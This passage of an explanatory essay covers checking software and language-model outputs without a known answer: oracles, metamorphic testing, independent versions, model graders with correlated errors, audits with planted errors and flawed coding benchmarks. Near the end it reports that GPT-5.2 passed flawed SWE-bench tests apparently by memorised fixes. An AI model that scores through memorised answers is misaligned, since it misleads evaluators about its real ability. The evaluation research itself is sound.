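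The engineers could find the mistake by switching off the mains for a few minutes, with precautions, and letting the generator power the actual building. This would test the generator against what the hospital uses rather than against the specification. The tax office's rate is a similar outside standard for the till. But many AI systems answer questions whose correct answers nobody can look up, so testing them requires methods that work without a known answer.

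## Checking outputs when the right answer is unknown

An engineer who uses a program to predict how wind will move an unbuilt bridge has no known answer to check the output against. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs non-testable, because people write them "in order to determine the answer in the first place". She also used the term for programs whose outputs somebody could check in principle, but only with an impractical amount of work.

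### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, such as a known answer, a rule or a human judge. Software engineers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts oracles by where they come from. Engineers can take one from a formal specification, derive one from another source, such as an older version of the program, or rely on the rule that no program should crash. If none of these is enough, a person has to judge the outputs.

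Having people judge outputs is expensive. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models the same 737 questions requiring written answers. The models produced 11,055 answers, so legal experts scored only a sample and other language models graded the rest.

An oracle can accept a wrong output or reject a right one, and Barr and colleagues note that in general no oracle avoids both mistakes. A partial oracle can still be useful. DevelopSense, a website about software testing, gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72. Cosines always lie between −1 and 1, so a tester can tell that 4.2 is wrong without knowing the right answer. But the same rule would accept 0.5, which is also wrong.

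### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing applies rules of this kind to several outputs at once. It has four steps:

1. The tester finds a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs.
2. She takes an input and changes it to make a second, related input.
3. She runs the program on both.
4. If the two outputs break the relation, at least one of them is wrong.

Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates e^*a*, where e is a constant used throughout mathematics. Whatever the value of *a*, e^*a* × e^(−*a*) must equal 1. Suppose a programmer estimates e^*a* by adding the first four terms of an infinite series, 1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *a*³/6, which is too few. A tester who tries 1 and −1 gets:

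Output for 1: 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1667 = 2.6667

Output for −1: 1 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.1667 = 0.3333

Product: 2.6667 × 0.3333 = 0.89, not 1

She has found an error without knowing the value of e.

For language models, the relation is often that a paraphrase should get the same answer. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, describe a test in which GPT-4 read a description of a man and had to decide whether it followed that he was performing. It answered "neutral", meaning that the description left the matter open. When the researchers paraphrased the input, it answered "entailment", meaning that the statement did follow. The two answers can't both be right. (The first was, because the man could have been playing at home.)

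Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, running 561,267 tests. The models broke the relation in 18 per cent of tests on average, and in up to 80 per cent for a single relation. The test inputs came from collections with known answers, so the researchers could also check how often the models answered the original input incorrectly.

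| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

The method is valuable in the tests in the lower left of the table, where checking the original answers alone would have found nothing wrong. But the original answer was wrong in about 37 per cent of tests, and in nearly three-quarters of those the relation still held. Some of these answers may have been acceptable, since one of the four tasks often has several right answers and the researchers kept only one for each input. The relation held even more often in question answering, though, in 21 of every 24 tests with a wrong original answer.

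The method also raises false alarms. The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged that 62 per cent were real errors. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software they used, the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was changing the input too much or too little. One change, meant to imitate a misspelling, turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a model that can't read the result isn't necessarily at fault. In other cases, the program that compared the answers flagged a violation even though both were right, as with "son" and "successor" for the relation of Charles II to Charles I.

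A relation can be false. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of software that reads YAML, a format for storing data. The test was based on the relation that adding spaces to the end of a file makes no difference, but in some YAML files those spaces are part of the text. *LGMT* (2026) derives its relations from formal logic to avoid such mistakes, though translating the formulas into English can still change their meaning.

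Cho's team tested models that are now old, so the error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Errors may still be hard to fix in newer models, however. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), by the same group, points out that a failed test of ordinary software leads the programmer to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's inconsistency may lie in billions of parameters.

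### Errors that satisfy the relation

Checking the relation between outputs will miss an error that affects related inputs in the same way. Suppose the programmer computes e^x with the number 2 in place of e. The outputs for 1 and −1 are 2 and 0.5, whose product is 1 as required, and the relation holds for every other input too. The till set to 15 per cent also passes if the relation is that doubling the price should double the tax, because it charges £30 on £200 and £60 on £400. A language model that has learned a false date may give it in answer to every paraphrase of the question.

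A relation can reveal a design error if the tester takes it from a source outside the design, such as the law. In the simplified example of Robodebt, a casual worker earned A$26,000 in fortnights for which she claimed nothing. By law, those earnings could not affect what she was due in the other fortnights. A tester could therefore delete them from her record and expect her debt to stay the same. Under averaging, the debt would fall from A$5,850 to zero. The tester would then know that the method was wrong without working out what the woman owed.

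### Comparing independent versions

When engineers don't know the right answer, they can also write a second version of the program and compare the outputs. Barr and colleagues call this second program a pseudo-oracle. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

The benefit depends on how often the versions fail together. Suppose each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same input only about 3 times in a million. If they all fail on the same inputs, this rises to 1,000 times in a million, and three versions are no safer than one.

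In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for an imaginary system that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the rest each failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and on a few inputs eight failed.

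The programmers had worked separately, but some inputs were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same ones. Programs written separately therefore can't be assumed to fail independently, though one experiment with students and a single problem can't show how strong this effect is elsewhere. All 27 programs also followed the same specification, so comparing them could not have revealed a mistake in it.

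### Using one language model to grade another

Language models have more in common than those programs did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. One of their datasets had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

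In an invented example, a grader answers 100 such questions and marks another model's answer as right whenever the two answers match. The grader is right on 80 questions and the other model on 70.

| | Questions | Grader's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | Right |
| Only the grader right | 15 | Wrong |
| Only the other model right | 5 | Wrong |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 6 | Wrong |
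| Both wrong, with the same answer | 9 | Right |

The grader gives the other model 74 marks instead of 70 because it accepted nine wrong answers and rejected five right ones. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the grader's own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Such a grader can help an expert choose which answers to check. In the example, it disagrees with the other model on 26 questions, which include 21 of that model's 30 errors. An expert who checked only those 26 would find most of the errors with about a quarter of the work, but would miss the nine that both models make.

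Adding more models may not help. Manrique and colleagues report that, on the 305 multiple-choice questions in the Colombian study, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. That figure overstates how often models share errors if it includes questions that only one model got wrong, where agreement is automatic. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting did not reliably select the right answer.

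A grader that sees another model's answer before forming its own can also be misled by that answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer from another source if that answer was already plausible to the model. If two sources are wrong equally often, the one whose mistakes resemble the model's own will therefore mislead it more.

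Knight and Leveson's result suggests that a developer can't assume a grader's errors are independent just because a different company built it, and Kim's result suggests that choosing a better grader won't make them independent either. A better grader may still be the right choice, because it has fewer errors to share. Kim's team recommend measuring each grader's mistakes on questions with known answers. Developers can also give the grader an answer written by an expert, as Manrique's team did for the written questions. Their automatic scores ranked the models in nearly the same order as human experts did, but the grader was only comparing texts with the expert's answer, which served as the outside standard.

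### Random audits and planted errors

Experts can check a random sample when they can't check everything. As with a bank's lottery for refused applicants, choosing at random lets them draw conclusions about the cases they didn't see. Suppose a company's chatbot has produced 10,000 answers, of which 2 per cent are wrong. Reviewers check 200 of them but notice only half of the errors they read:

Expected number of errors found = 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2

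If the company takes this result at face value, it will put the error rate at 1 per cent and expect 100 wrong answers in all, when there are 200. There is also a 13 per cent chance that the reviewers will find nothing:

(1 − 0.02 × 0.5)²⁰⁰ = 0.13

A detection rate of one half is not especially low. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators caught only 30 per cent of the wrong answers from one trained model.

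To estimate the detection rate, the company can plant errors. Someone takes 40 answers that experts have confirmed, puts a mistake in each and mixes them in with the 200, without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers catch 20 of the 40, their detection rate is about 50 per cent:

Estimated errors in the sample = 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4

Estimated error rate = 4 ÷ 200 = 2 per cent

The estimate is still rough because it depends on just two detected wrong answers. Even if the detection rate is exactly 50 per cent, the true number of wrong answers could plausibly be from about 20 to 700 of the 10,000. Checking more answers would narrow this range.

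The planted errors also have to be as hard to notice as the real ones. If the company plants obvious mistakes and the reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, it will estimate the error rate as 1.1 per cent, barely better than its earlier estimate. People also can't plant errors that they don't recognise as errors. If everyone at a tax office wrongly believed that the tax rate was 15 per cent, nobody would think of planting receipts with that rate, and reviewers would approve the real receipts that had it.

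Programmers use the same method to test automatic oracles. In *OASIs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues describe a tool that plants faults in Java programs to find out which ones an oracle misses. The tool also generates test cases to reveal correct behaviour that the oracle would reject.

### When the oracle is wrong

*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, by the testing specialist Cem Kaner, describes oracles as useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision. Even tests that many experts have approved can mislead in this way. SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI programmers, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a fault report and the code as it was before a human fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The oracle is a set of the original project's tests, which the model doesn't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each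 of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

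| Finding | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for functions that the problem doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other material flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No material flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the fault report, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another, the report described one fault but the tests covered three.

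The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the problems that OpenAI selected because a model often failed them. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. Some of their tests may have the opposite flaw and accept wrong fixes, which an auditor who looks only at failures is unlikely to find.

The best models scored close to 83.6 per cent, the score a model would get by solving every problem except those 82. That was not necessarily the limit, because some models could pass flawed tests after seeing the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that setting and the software version that introduced it. A correct fix without the setting could therefore fail the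 tests, while a memorised fix could pass.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement because tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks, so if the estimate applies to those, about 220 are broken. An individual who audited the whole set, quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. The two auditors may have used different criteria.

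OpenAI conducted both audits itself. It sells coding models, and tests that reject correct fixes lower those models' scores, so it had a reason to look for such flaws. But the first audit also counted against a benchmark that OpenAI had helped create, and outsiders can check the audit's examples because the problems and tests are public.

The Colombian law benchmark had a smaller fault of this kind. Experts had reviewed every question and edited 93 per cent of the final set, but one option still read "thirty percent (10%)". Manrique and colleagues noticed it when they looked at the questions that almost every model had got wrong. Such questions are worth checking because failure by many good models may mean that the answer key is mistaken. This check won't find a mistake in the key that the models share, since they would all be marked correct.

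### What each method can miss

| Method | Outside standard | Errors it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic testing | A relation that people know must hold | Errors that affect related inputs in the same way |
| Comparison between versions | Another program written for the same job | Errors the versions share, including those in a common specification |
| Grading by another model | The grader's own answers, or an expert's answer if it has one | Wrong answers that both models give, or mistakes in the expert's answer |
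| Random audit | The reviewers' knowledge | Errors outside the sample, and errors the reviewers don't recognise |
| Planted errors, used with an audit | Mistakes that someone made on purpose | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Benchmark with fixed tests | Results that somebody recorded in advance | Mistakes in those results that the system shares, and wrong outputs the tests don't cover |

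Combining these methods helps most when their standards come from different sources. If a company's engineers use the same mistaken specification to choose the relations, write the second program, and brief the reviewers, an output can pass all three checks and still be wrong.
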